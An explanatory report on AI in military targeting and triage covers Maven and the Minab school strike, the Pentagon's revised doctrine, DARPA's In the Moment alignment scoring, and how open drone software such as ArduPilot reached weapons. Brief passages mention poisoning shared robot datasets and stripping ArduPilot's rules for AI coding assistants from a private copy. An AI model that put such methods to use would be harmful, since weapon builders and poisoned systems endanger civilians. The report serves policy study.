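The United States acknowledges its own targeting software, the Maven Smart System. The system, made by the American company Palantir, grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to analyse drone footage with AI. By March 2026 every US regional command was using the system, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

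Maven identifies possible targets and helps to enable attacks on them. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that, according to Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications into a shared picture of the battlefield. It then identified the unit best placed to strike each target, and generated options for the direction of attack and the munition. Anthropic's language model Claude was one of Maven's components. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, says Claude was used to scan and summarise documents.

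The main benefit has been speed. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that a US Army corps used Maven to do with 20 people what had taken 2,000 in 2003. Kane and Chaudhry put the output at roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. That is one every 86 seconds. If 20 people had worked all 24 hours, they could have spent 29 minutes of labour on each target, compared with 48 hours for 2,000 people.

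The figure of 29 minutes is only an illustration, because the real staffing in Iran is not public and analysts had studied many of the fixed targets years before. But the comparison shows that the saving comes from replacing human labour, and software that replaces 99% of that labour also removes most of the chances for a person to notice something odd.

The public figures on Maven's accuracy are old, and the software has changed a great deal since then, so they are a poor guide to its performance in Iran. In tests reported in 2024, Maven correctly identified objects 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Just Security adds that the test involved identifying tanks and that Maven's accuracy fell to 30% in snow. Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill would require AI for the use of force to make no more errors than trained operators, a standard the 2024 version would not have met.

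A system can also recognise an object correctly and still contribute to a fatal mistake about the people in it. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) recounts the US raid that killed the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria in October 2019. Maven detected a vehicle near the raid that the people watching had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Two people in the vehicle died. The survivor, who lost an arm, said all three were farm workers on their way home from an olive press, but the US military rejected his claim. If his account is right, the fatal mistake was about who was in the vehicle, and a test of Maven's object detection would not count it as an error because the vehicle was really there.

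### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, at least one US missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A United Nations mission reported 157 deaths, and Kane and Chaudhry give 156, including 120 children. The Associated Press (2026) noted in July that the US government had neither directly accepted blame nor released its findings.

There is fairly good evidence that outdated targeting data caused the mistake. The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. An Amnesty International analysis of satellite images, reported by Air Force Times, found that the building was inside the base's perimeter until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016. By 2026 the school had its own website. In March, US military investigators preliminarily concluded that their own forces were responsible and had used outdated targeting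 data. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using such data shows a failure to meet the law of war's requirement to take all feasible precautions.

Unnamed officials have since explained how the data stayed out of date, according to a *Los Angeles Times* investigation summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. An analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool, but nobody had connected that tool to the official target database, which dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Staff reviewed the building several times without updating its entry. Target vetting, a further check of the underlying intelligence, was optional, and it is unclear whether anyone requested it.

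Three sources also told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The warnings appeared in the Pentagon's target-development platform, and the stated reason for bypassing them was "expediency". If this is right, the software correctly indicated that the information was out of date, and people who had the authority to stop continued anyway.

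Maven's part in choosing the school is still disputed. In March, Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, blamed people. They thought the base had been on a target list that analysts had compiled over decades, and that AI mostly helped with unknown or moving targets. The New York Times (2026) also reported in March that investigators were examining whether AI was to blame, and that Claude did not create targets directly but was used with Maven to identify points of interest. In August, Kane and Chaudhry still saw no evidence of a discrete AI error.

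Later reporting gives the software a larger role. *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) makes a stronger claim in its headline than in its text, which relays Bloomberg's account of an unreleased Pentagon review. In that account, overreliance on AI is one cause alongside flawed intelligence, outdated images and staffing cuts. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. He is probably right, but few people had claimed otherwise, and the Pentagon had still not published its inquiry.

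These accounts can be reconciled. Analysts may have put the base on a list many years ago, and Maven may have retrieved that entry and ranked it highly for the first day. In that case, the software worked as designed but still helped send a missile to a school, because it quickly put an old human mistake at the top of a commander's screen. Maven's logs, if complete, would show whether that happened and who dismissed any warning.

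Each of these versions weakens the reassuring argument. A human almost certainly approved the strike, but reviewers seem to have had too little time, and the information they needed was in a tool that did not feed the target database. The commanders had plenty of authority but were not required to use it, because the vetting step was optional and the warnings could be bypassed.

### The new doctrine and the September hearing

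In April 2026, two months after the strike, the Pentagon approved a new version of its targeting doctrine, the guidance that commanders follow when they choose and attack targets. It did not announce the change, which Bloomberg revealed in June. As relayed in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026), a human operator starts each action under the existing procedures, but the revised text anticipates systems in which AI could start some steps while a person supervises.

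The Pentagon has not released the full text of the doctrine, so outsiders cannot tell which actions a machine may start. *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?* (Wondrasek, 2026) quotes the doctrine's key phrase as "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and concludes that we can no longer assume a human always pulls the trigger. That conclusion goes too far, because the "actions" might be attacks or requests for another satellite image. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI tools do not select and strike targets on their own, and the doctrine also reportedly warns against "over-reliance on AI output without human oversight".

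The change matters even on the mildest reading, because monitoring a process is harder than initiating it. When a person has to start each step, nothing happens while that person is busy or unsure. A process in which the machine starts each step continues unless someone notices a problem and intervenes, so a distracted or overloaded monitor has the same effect as one who approves.

This was also the concern at the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's 16 September hearing, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). The commission is made up of members of the House of Representatives and can hold hearings but cannot write laws. Oliverio reports that witnesses said human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions that involve AI. The five witnesses came from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance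 and the University of Massachusetts Boston. None came from the Pentagon or Palantir, so the hearing is better evidence of what critics argue than of whether they are right.

A more consequential proposal, in the House's draft of the 2027 defence bill, would direct the Pentagon to extend Directive 3000.09 to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called that a "big change". The extension would bring much of what Maven does under a policy that now covers only weapon systems.

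### The case that decision support saves civilians

The opposing argument is that software could save many civilian lives by reducing misidentification in air strikes. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) cites a study of more than 2,000 incidents, which found that misidentification caused half of the cases of civilian harm in Afghanistan. People made nearly all of those mistakes without AI. The study also found that special operations missions succeeded more often as they harmed fewer civilians, so commanders should want such software for military reasons too.

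Software could have caught the mistake at Minab. Albergotti argues that an automatic comparison of old and new satellite images, or even an internet search, might have revealed the school. Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings. Targeting experts told the *Los Angeles Times* that an automated check against services like Google Maps could flag such sites for a person to review. Central Command seems to agree. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that the command has tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence.

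This shows that decision support could reduce civilian deaths, but evidence that it has done so is much harder to find. Shabibi found no sign that Maven reduced harm to civilians in Somalia, where the US military introduced it in December 2017. Harm to civilians instead increased. This does not show that Maven caused the increase, because the Trump administration had loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia earlier that year and the military has not disclosed which strikes used Maven. The finding still weakens the claim that decision support is already reducing civilian deaths.

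The benefit also depends on what commanders do with the time they save. Suppose a headquarters strikes 100 targets a day and five of them are wrong, an error rate of 5%. New software cuts the rate to 2% but lets the headquarters strike 1,000 targets a day, so it now makes 20 mistakes a day. The rate would have to fall to 0.5% to keep the number at five. A tenfold increase is realistic, since Just Security reports that Maven allowed an increase of about that size in Iran.

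If a war has a fixed list of 10,000 targets, striking them in ten days instead of a hundred does not increase the total, and the better software would reduce the mistakes from 500 to 200. A defender of the software could fairly make this argument, but it fails if faster targeting leads commanders to add targets that they would otherwise have left alone.

Commanders could also use the saved time for checking. Wondrasek describes proposals by Eli Talbert that would slow the irreversible steps. The analyst who finds a target would not be the person who authorises the attack, and would record a first judgment before seeing the software's confidence score. Some civilian evidence supports recording a judgment first. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues at Harvard found that having people commit to an answer before seeing an AI's advice reduced overreliance on wrong advice more than simple explanations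 did, though the participants liked it less. They were judging the nutritional content of meals, so the result may not hold for air strikes.

Slower checking needs staff, and the Pentagon has been cutting them. Crootof reports that the Pentagon had hired about 166 people to reduce civilian harm under a 2022 plan, and that Hegseth eliminated their positions. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, retired Air Force general David Deptula says a targeting system designed for fighting insurgents would be unlikely to help in a war with China, where everything would happen faster and on a larger scale. If he is right, the conditions under which decision support protects civilians are least likely to exist in the largest wars.

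### Triage and DARPA's In the Moment

Although delay often protects people in targeting, it can kill casualties in triage, the sorting of wounded people by how urgently they need care. If one medic has 40 casualties and spends 60 seconds confirming the software's advice on each, the last casualty waits 39 minutes for a first look. Someone bleeding from a major artery can die in a few minutes. Having a human check every decision, the usual remedy for doubtful software, can therefore lead to deaths.

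DARPA announced In the Moment in 2022 to study whether people would delegate such decisions to an algorithm. It chose triage because experts disagree about it even when they have the same facts. This disagreement rules out the usual test for a classifier, which is to compare its answers with the correct ones.

The programme replaced the correct answer with a comparison to particular people:

1. Researchers look for attributes that explain why experts make different choices, such as their tolerance of risk, and measure them by giving the experts difficult scenarios.
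2. Developers adjust an algorithm to match the attributes of a chosen expert or group, and calculate a score for how closely its decisions agree with theirs.
3. Triage professionals then compare decisions by a human, an adjusted algorithm and an ordinary one, without knowing which is which, and choose the decision-maker to whom they would delegate.

DARPA planned to begin with small units in remote places and move on to mass-casualty events. A separate group was to work on the legal, moral and ethical questions.

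The most accessible results concern language models. In 2024 Brian Hu and colleagues, most of them at the software company Kitware, published 62 triage scenarios covering six attributes: protocol focus, fairness, risk aversion, continuing care (finishing with the current patient before moving on), moral desert (considering whether a casualty was to blame for what happened) and utilitarianism. They found that describing the desired attribute in the prompt could move several openly available models towards the matching choices. This worked better when they also prompted the models with the opposite attribute and counted those answers as votes against. *DecisionFlow* (2025) used high and low versions of the same six attributes, giving 12 targets.

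These results show that developers can steer a model's choices on written multiple-choice questions, but not that the choices are good. For example, a model that is meant to display low fairness gets a high score if it discriminates between casualties. The results also do not answer DARPA's main question, which depends on the blind comparison with real triage professionals. Much less information about the results of that comparison is public. Even a strong result there would measure trust rather than survival, and a medic may prefer an algorithm that shares the medic's own bad habits.

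Some of these attributes also conflict with the law. Article 12 of the First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order in which wounded soldiers, including enemy soldiers, are treated. An algorithm that faithfully copied a medic who treated friends first, or who made the guilty wait, would be well aligned but unlawful. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) shows how military aims can enter such decisions. In its example, a commander lets a machine take on risk to save a wounded soldier and to "preserve combat power". Both aims support the same decision here, but they would conflict if the most useful soldier were also the least badly hurt.

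Triage on purely medical grounds still involves hard choices. Suppose a medic can treat only one of two casualties in time. Casualty A has a 60% chance of surviving without immediate treatment and a 90% chance with it. Casualty B's chances are 10% and 50%. Treating A first gives 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.0 expected survivors, and treating B first gives 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1. Over 100 such pairs, if the software always puts B first, on average 40 more Bs and 30 fewer As survive than if it always puts A first. Ten more people survive overall, but 30 As die who would have lived if the medic had treated them first, even though the software has no weapon and made no mistake.

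Most developers respond by keeping a person in charge. *ATRACT* does so, and *Multimodal Bayesian Network for Robust Assessment of Casualties in Autonomous Triage* (2025), which describes an entry in a separate DARPA competition, promises future safeguards to keep its system a tool for expert responders. This is sensible when there are enough responders. If one medic had 40 casualties, the developers would have to show that the medic's checks save more people than die because of the delay, and the result may differ between a burst artery and a broken arm.

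In the Moment's method could be applied outside medicine, because its alignment score can compare two sets of choices on any subject. A developer could measure a commander's tolerance of risk with scenarios about air strikes and adjust a targeting program to match.

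## How general autonomy components pass from research into weapons

Much of the software in autonomous machines, like DARPA's alignment score, is not tied to one purpose. A foundational autonomy component is a capability, such as navigation, perception or planning, that developers can build into many systems, armed or unarmed. Researchers often develop one for an unarmed machine and publish it, and other people then decide where else to use it.

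### What a rescue drone and an armed drone share

Suppose a fire service sends four drones into a valley after an earthquake. Navigation software locates each drone, even where cliffs block satellite signals. Perception software searches the camera images for people. Planning software chooses a route that avoids power lines and leaves enough battery for the return. Coordination software divides the valley among the drones and reassigns the area of any drone that drops out.

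An army looking for enemy soldiers in the same valley needs all four functions. A jammer, rather than a cliff, may block the satellite signals, but the drone can estimate its position in much the same way. The perception software would need more training, because telling a soldier from a farmer is harder than finding a person. The two systems differ most in what happens after a drone finds someone.

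Code can be reused in a weapon more readily than its test results can. A rescue team wants software that reports anything that might be a person, because a false alarm causes only a short detour, while a missed casualty may die. In an armed drone, the same setting would produce many false targets. Thousands of successful rescue searches would therefore be poor evidence that the software was safe to connect to a weapon, particularly as nobody on those searches was trying to deceive it.

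### Four ways a component changes purpose

Technology of this kind is usually called "dual use", a term with two meanings. In *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?*, Righetti and Boulanin (2026) explain that arms-control and export-control officials generally use it for technology with both civilian and military uses. In wider debates, it describes something made for a good purpose that somebody may turn to a harmful one. Righetti and Boulanin adopt the second meaning but add that military use is not necessarily harmful.

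Neither meaning covers how the second use came about, although this affects who could have prevented it. With intended dual use, the maker plans for both uses from the start, as when a company sells the same navigation package to hauliers and armies. The company knows its military customers and can test the package for their conditions.

Repurposing a component means using it for something its makers did not plan. Calling the new use misuse means judging it wrong, usually because it is illegal or seriously harmful. The Islamic State repurposed and misused commercial drones and open-source control software in terrorist attacks. Ukraine repurposed a hobbyists' autopilot to attack Russian bombers. Bombers are lawful targets in a war, but the autopilot's developers oppose any armed use of it, so whether this was misuse depends on whether one applies the law of war or the developers' rules.

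A component's purpose can also expand gradually. Project Maven's software went from analysing drone footage to helping commanders choose targets. In a history like this, no single step may look like the point where the software became part of a weapon, so a review triggered by a specific event, such as a new contract, can easily miss the change.

### From a paper to a fielded weapon

A component typically passes through several groups of people on its way into a weapon:

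| Stage | Who does the work | What they can see of the final use | Weapons review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | Researchers | Plausible uses only | None |
| Code | Researchers or volunteers | Who asks for help, but rarely who downloads the code | None |
| Shared platform | Maintainers of widely used robot software | Patterns of use, from forums and the news | None |
| Integration | A company, army workshop or volunteer group | The planned weapon and usually the customer | Begins here if a state is developing or buying the weapon |
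| Fielded system | Armed forces | Actual targets and results | Should already be complete |

A paper may describe a new way to steer a drone through a forest, but readers need skill and time to reproduce it. Published code saves them much of that work. If the maintainers of a shared platform such as a popular autopilot adopt the method, people who have never read the paper can use it on many kinds of hardware. An integrator then combines the platform with an airframe, a radio and perhaps a warhead.

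The groups that assemble components into weapons can be small. Escadrone, a Ukrainian non-profit group founded in 2022, was making 1,000 attack drones a month by May 2023, each for less than $500. Such a group can use years of other people's work on motors, radios and flight control without anyone in those fields knowing.

A state's duty to review new weapons under Article 36 can begin during research if an army commissions a component for a particular weapon. The duty does not normally apply to a university's research on flying drones through forests, and non-state armed groups have no such duty at any stage. US reviews can also come late if someone arms a vehicle after its software is finished.

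The researchers who develop a method know best where it fails, but they are usually absent when reviewers examine the weapon that uses it. Reviewers could reduce this problem by requiring the integrator to list every outside component, its version and its known failures. Reviewers would still have to check whether the researchers' tests resembled combat.

### ArduPilot and Operation Spiderweb

ArduPilot is a free autopilot for drones, model aircraft, ground vehicles and submarines. Chris Anderson, one of its three founders, built an early prototype with a Lego Mindstorms kit and started a website for amateur drone builders in 2007, according to Rudra's *This Open Source Software Was Used in Ukraine's Drone Attack on Russia*. Volunteers and paid developers now maintain the software, according to its development site. They publish it under version 3 of the GNU General Public License, which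 lets anyone run, copy and change it.

On 1 June 2025 the Security Service of Ukraine (SBU) used small first-person-view drones to attack bombers deep inside Russia. Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025) gives the official Ukrainian figure of 117 drones. Trucks carried them close to the airbases in wooden containers with roofs that opened remotely. The SBU targeted five bases, but the munitions meant for one exploded on the way. From video and satellite images, Janes' analysts concluded that the drones had destroyed 12 aircraft, 11 of them bombers, damaged two more and possibly damaged another eight. Ukrainian reports gave a total of 41 destroyed or damaged.

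404 Media's *Ukraine's Massive Drone Attack Was Powered by Open Source Software* publicised ArduPilot's role and reported that the attack had wiped out a third of Russia's long-range bombers. Janes' lower count makes that figure look exaggerated. The evidence that the drones used ArduPilot is better, because footage released from the operation showed its Mission Planner program and a flight along pre-set waypoints. Janes' analysts thought that pilots probably took over near the targets.

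It is less clear what the drones did when their radio links failed. The SBU said some lost signal, continued along a planned route "using artificial intelligence", and detonated on reaching a designated target. Chatham House's *Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025) cites reports that Ukraine had trained AI on old Russian aircraft in museums to find their weak points. In *We have the technology*, Winberg disputes the emphasis on AI because the SBU's own videos show planned routes and human pilots steering the drones towards their targets.

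These accounts are compatible if the videos come from drones that kept their links. Following stored waypoints doesn't require AI, and there is no good evidence that ArduPilot selected any target. Even on the SBU's account, a drone that continues to a target someone has designated is a semi-autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definitions. ArduPilot contributed navigation, which is still substantial because a drone that drifts away when its link fails can't reach its target.

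ArduPilot's founders were astonished by its use in the attack. Anderson said the software was "launched from my basement 18 years ago". His co-founder Jason Short, who said he had only wanted to make flying robots, wrote, "Not in a million years would I have predicted this outcome" (Hamill, 2025, *Battlefield vibe coding and the open source future of drone warfare*).

ArduPilot's current developers had addressed armed use years earlier in their code of conduct (ArduPilot, 2018). They pledge not to "knowingly support or facilitate" weaponization and to try to understand the intent behind work that may lead to a weapon. The code forbids contributors from modifying ArduPilot for weapons or knowingly designing, testing or using armed systems that run it, even when they are not representing the project. Maintainers can reject a contribution or ban the person who made it.

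ArduPilot's code of conduct binds contributors, but someone who only downloads the software can put it in a weapon without breaking its licence. If the maintainers found out, they could ban that person from the project's forum. A ban would not stop the person from using the software.

ArduPilot's developers seem to understand this well. In a forum discussion from before the attack, *To what extent is this ecosystem used in military cases?*, one member of the project explained that the team had voted to stay out of weaponized systems. He wrote that in practice this meant not supporting or advertising them, and that ArduPilot was already being used as a weapon in numerous conflicts. He also saw only a thin line between weaponized systems and search-and-rescue equipment. Another participant was uneasy that ArduPilot supports dropping bags of flour or fruit, because dropping a bomb involves the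 same aiming problem. Removing that feature would also affect people who use it to drop medicine or life jackets.

In a second discussion, *Does anyone know how well ArduPilot stands up against EW?*, a user asked about electronic warfare in Ukraine, and a project member replied that the team would not discuss military matters. Such refusals have some value because expert advice is scarce and the maintainers control their own time. But they also deprive the maintainers of reports about failures in combat. The Patriot crews' experience suggests that developers need such reports, and some of the faults will also affect rescue drones.

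ArduPilot has since extended the rule to AI coding tools, with guidelines that forbid AI assistants from generating code that supports weaponization. The guidelines may stop a careless contribution to the official version, but a weapon builder can delete them from a private copy before asking an assistant for help.

The founders' views may also differ from the current team's. Changelog, a software podcast, invited Anderson on after hearing his talk "How I convinced the Pentagon to use open source drones". The development team decided on the code of conduct, and the hundreds of people who have worked on ArduPilot do not all share the belief behind it.

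### Drone racing from Zurich to Abu Dhabi

ArduPilot was already a mature platform when Ukraine used it in Spiderweb. Autonomous drone racing is at an earlier stage, but the military industry has been interested in it for years. *AlphaPilot*, a paper on the University of Zurich team's racing system, describes a 2019 contest that the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin launched with the Drone Racing League. A team from Delft University of Technology won the $1 million grand prize, and the Zurich team came second.

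In 2023 the Zurich group presented Swift, the first autonomous drone to beat human champions in real races. Its controller was a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, like the X-62A's. According to the University of Zurich's *Drone race*, the controller learned from a month of simulated flying, which took less than an hour on a desktop computer. The team used recordings from real flights to make the simulator more accurate. Swift won 15 of 25 races against three champions on a track the researchers had set up.

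Intel, the Swiss National Science Foundation and the European Research Council, none of them military funders, paid for the work. The Zurich team still withheld the full source code to guard against misuse. It published recordings of the races and pseudocode, which outlines the algorithms but cannot be run.

Swift's network sent its commands to a small flight computer running Betaflight, a free program popular with racing pilots. Righetti and Boulanin report that Ukrainian drone makers now widely use Betaflight in attack drones. Because the researchers and the weapon makers use the same platform, moving a method between them may take less work. This doesn't mean that Swift's controller has reached those weapons, since Betaflight predates Swift and works without it.

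TU Delft won the race in Abu Dhabi in April 2025, using a drone supplied by the organisers on a track they had designed. Kumar, in *AI drone beats human pilot in Abu Dhabi’s $1 million prize pool*, names the organisers as the Abu Dhabi Autonomous Racing League and the Drone Champions League. According to TU Delft, its drone competed against 13 other autonomous drones and then beat three former world champions in knockout races. It was the first autonomous drone to beat human pilots at an international competition outside the researchers' own laboratory.

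In *MonoRace* (2026), Stavrow Bahnam and colleagues at Delft explain how the drone flew with one camera and no outside help:

1. A network marks the square racing gates in each camera image.
2. Software finds the gates' corners and compares them with a map of the track to calculate the drone's position.
3. A filter combines this position with readings from motion sensors, and rejects measurements that look implausible.
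4. A second network turns the position, speed and next gates into commands for the four motors, 500 times a second.

The second network has three layers of 64 artificial neurons, with roughly 10,000 learned numbers in total, and is small enough to run on a cheap microcontroller. The drone reached 28 metres per second, or about 100 km/h, and once completed two laps when half of its camera images were corrupted. A drone that can tolerate bad images would be useful in smoke from a forest fire or a battle.

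The motor network also shows that a component can pass through several civil projects before anyone considers using it in weapons. ESA (2025) traces it to the European Space Agency's Advanced Concepts Team, which studied such networks for spacecraft. Testing them in space was difficult, so the team worked with Delft, which had drones. The European Union then partly funded the racing version through Horizon Europe, a research programme that requires a focus on civil applications. That requirement applies to the funded project and doesn't restrict who can read the results.

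Much of the racing system would be useless in a weapon without further work. It needs square gates at known positions, and it cannot detect other drones. In a race between four autonomous drones, Delft's aircraft flew into another team's and finished third. The motor network and the methods for handling bad sensor data are more general, and these are the parts that *MonoRace* predicts will spread.

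Bahnam and colleagues acknowledge that such speeds "immediately suggest military applications", for both defence and attack. They "hope and expect" that most use will be civilian, because faster drones can use less energy and fly longer missions. Delft's announcement mentions blood samples, defibrillators and disaster searches. These benefits are real, but the expectation is doubtful because armed forces have already made human-piloted racing drones one of the main weapons of the war in Ukraine, and they have an obvious interest in a controller that is faster than the pilots.

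No public report appears to place Swift's or Delft's controller in a weapon. The two teams made different choices about release. Zurich did not make its champion-level racing software available in 2023, but less than three years later Delft published a detailed account of a similar system, *MonoRace*, and it lists data and code for that system among its 2026 publications.

### The case that open robotics threatens peace

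Ludovic Righetti, a roboticist at New York University, and Vincent Boulanin, of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, want researchers to think about these choices before they publish. They want robotics research to stay open and argue that restricting it indiscriminately would do great damage. But they complain that roboticists have far less guidance than biologists or nuclear scientists on what to release and how.

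Righetti and Boulanin describe three ways openness can create danger, one of which is by making military robots easier and cheaper to build. Besides Betaflight and the Islamic State's drones, they cite ROS, civilian robot software that now has a military offshoot called ROS-M. They also cite reports that the US and Chinese militaries have used Meta's open Llama language models.

Openness can also help attackers interfere with other people's robots. Righetti and Boulanin cite an attempt to hide a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool distributed with Linux, and a survey in which most ROS users admitted they did not invest enough in cybersecurity. In these cases the harm comes from weak security, and the robot may never have had a military use.

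Their third concern is large shared datasets and trained models. Someone could insert misleading examples into a public dataset, and every robot that learned from it might inherit the fault. They also say that models that work on many kinds of robot are becoming "misuse-ready", because each new user has less engineering to do.

They recommend judging a release by estimating the likelihood and severity of misuse. Likelihood depends on the subject, how mature the work is and how researchers share it. A theoretical paper is harder to misuse than a documented software package. An open-source surgical robot could hurt someone, but flight-control software is riskier because a flying machine can cause harm on a larger scale. Severity depends on who would suffer, how widely and for how long, and whether the misuse would cause the harm directly.

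Researchers rate the likelihood and severity of misuse from one to three and multiply the two ratings to get a score. They can then accept the risk, avoid it by not publishing, reduce it, or alert others such as a government. A release with a low likelihood of misuse and high severity scores three, which is medium risk in the example matrix but low risk in its key. Much basic research on autonomy falls into this category, and the two labels call for different responses. Military Standard 882E would not allow the low-risk label if the misuse could kill someone.

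The borrowed measures come mainly from biology. Preprint servers for biology and medicine check submissions for dangerous content before posting them. Companies that make DNA to order commonly ask customers to identify themselves and explain what the DNA is for. Laboratories follow biosafety levels, and some AI companies have copied these levels for their models. Researchers who showed that drug-discovery software could also design toxic molecules left out the most dangerous details when they published.

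Righetti and Boulanin draw two lessons from this experience. First, openness has degrees, so a team can release part of its work, release it gradually or release it only to some people. Second, universities and companies need to support these options, because researchers who have never learned to assess such risks are unlikely to do so when they release their code.

Their plan for robotics has four parts:

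- **Education.** Universities would teach dual-use risk and cybersecurity in core robotics courses rather than in a separate ethics class.
- **Incentives.** Funders could require a risk assessment, journals and conferences could treat a good one as a scientific contribution, and professional societies could give awards for them.
- **Moderation.** Preprint servers and journals would screen high-risk papers, and some code repositories would ask users who they are and what they intend to do.
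- **Red lines.** Researchers and companies would identify unacceptable uses and write them into licences or terms of use.

The comparison with biology is weaker than it looks. Withholding robotics code has much less effect than refusing to sell DNA, which customers cannot easily make at home, because drone parts are ordinary consumer goods and other free autopilots exist. Righetti and Boulanin point out that any motivated group can build a crude mobile weapon from available parts. They present this as a reason for caution, but it is also a reason to expect that restricting one more package would prevent very little.

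The paper's examples show that armed groups use open software, but not how much it adds to their capabilities. The paper attributes the change in Ukraine mainly to cheap commercial drones, and the makers of many such drones keep their software closed. A fair test would compare what a group could build with and without a particular release. The paper's brief proposal to record real cases of military use and misuse is probably the most useful step in its plan, because it would begin to supply that evidence.

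### What limits on release can achieve

Any limit on open-source code has to do enough good to justify the burden on everyone else who uses it. Amanda Brock, who runs OpenUK, a body that promotes open technology, told Hamill that 92% of commercial software depends on open-source code. She compared restricting open source after Spiderweb to banning knives after a stabbing. OpenUK has an interest in opposing restrictions, but commercial software does depend on open source. Openness also lets outsiders find mistakes. The XZ Utils attacker got in by posing as a helpful volunteer, but an engineer outside the project noticed that his computer was running slightly slowly and could trace the problem because the code was public.

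**Staged release** means publishing a system in parts and watching for harm before publishing more, with the developer enforcing it. Righetti and Boulanin cite OpenAI's language models from GPT-2 to GPT-4, but only GPT-2 fits well. OpenAI published it in increasingly large versions during 2019 and never published GPT-4 for download. The method works only if misuse becomes visible between stages, but armed forces keep their uses secret. Ukraine, for example, planned Spiderweb for 18 months before anyone outside knew. The developer also can't recall the parts already released once people have copied them.

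Withholding the code, as the Zurich team did, avoids that problem but restricts only one team. Delft's 2025 win suggests that in a competitive field it may delay others by a couple of years at most. It also prevents other scientists from fully checking the work. A short delay can still be worthwhile if somebody uses it to prepare a defence, but the Zurich team announced no such plan.

**Licences that restrict use** depend on the copyright holder to discover breaches and go to court. They are not open source by the usual definition, which forbids discrimination against any field of work. ArduPilot's developers would find it especially hard to adopt one because the many contributors who own parts of the code would have to agree. Even if they did, existing copies would remain available on the old terms. A licence might deter a company that worries about lawsuits, but it will not stop an army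 at war or a terrorist group. Boston Dynamics, which forbids customers to arm its robots, can enforce its ban more easily because it sells hardware and can refuse repairs and updates.

Controlled access makes whoever runs the repository responsible for enforcement. Suppose 10,000 people a year ask for a flight-control package and 20 of them plan attacks on civilians. Checks on identity and purpose block 16 of the 20 but also wrongly refuse 2% of the others, about 200 students, hobbyists and rescue groups. If 12 of the 16 then find a copy or a substitute elsewhere, the checks have stopped four attackers. Stopping four attackers might justify the wrongful refusals if the package made mass killing easy, but it probably doesn't for an ordinary autopilot with several free alternatives.

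Technical locks, such as software that refuses to fly in certain areas, fail more simply. Anyone with the source code can delete them.

Export controls have the force of criminal law, and national authorities enforce them. Most Western countries base their lists of controlled dual-use goods on the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among 42 states. The lists cover drones that can fly beyond the operator's sight for an hour or more, or for half an hour if they can also handle strong gusts. A racing drone's battery lasts only a few minutes, well below either limit. Officials can sometimes require a licence for unlisted items, for example when an exporter knows they are for military use in a country under an arms embargo.

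The controls generally exempt basic research and anything already in the public domain, including copyrighted software that people may freely pass on. ArduPilot is therefore mostly exempt. This rule can encourage teams to post sensitive code publicly, because putting it behind an identity check and forbidding users to share it may forfeit the exemption and require an export licence. Governments could correct this by making it easier to share controlled code responsibly, but they would have to keep the exemption that ordinary science relies on.

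Universities and companies screen their partners, sometimes under government rules. A laboratory can find out whether a visiting researcher belongs to a military institute or whether a sponsor makes missiles. It may not know about a subcontractor or a partner's plans for five years later, and screening has no effect on people who only read published papers. Screening by nationality can also easily become discrimination.

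Governments designed export controls and most partner screening to keep technology from adversaries, so these measures would do little to stop a Dutch company from putting Delft's controller in a weapon for the Dutch army. A researcher who objects to armed use by any country needs another method, such as a contract that forbids such use or a refusal to work on the project.

Contracts are more promising than public licences because the researcher knows the other party and can refuse further help. A laboratory that adapts its software for a drone company could require notice before anyone adds a weapon and a new test of the software for that use. The company might still break the agreement, but the laboratory would have a named partner to hold to it, unlike ArduPilot's maintainers in June 2025.

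## How research groups describe their responsibility

Most people who publish an autonomy component never sign a contract with the people who later use it. They describe their responsibility in white papers, impact statements at the end of technical papers, university charters or terms of use. Some argue that their work is general and benefits civilians too. Others see their task as making military systems trustworthy, or expect whoever deploys the technology to do so safely. A few refuse certain uses. A handful of documents cannot show how common each position is.

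### General work with civilian benefits

In *Toward a Science of Autonomy for Physical Systems*, Arkin and Sukhatme (2015) argued for more US research on military autonomy, partly because civilians would benefit. The two roboticists, from the Georgia Institute of Technology and the University of Southern California, wrote the short white paper for the Computing Community Consortium, a committee that promotes computing research. The National Science Foundation, a civilian agency, supported the work.

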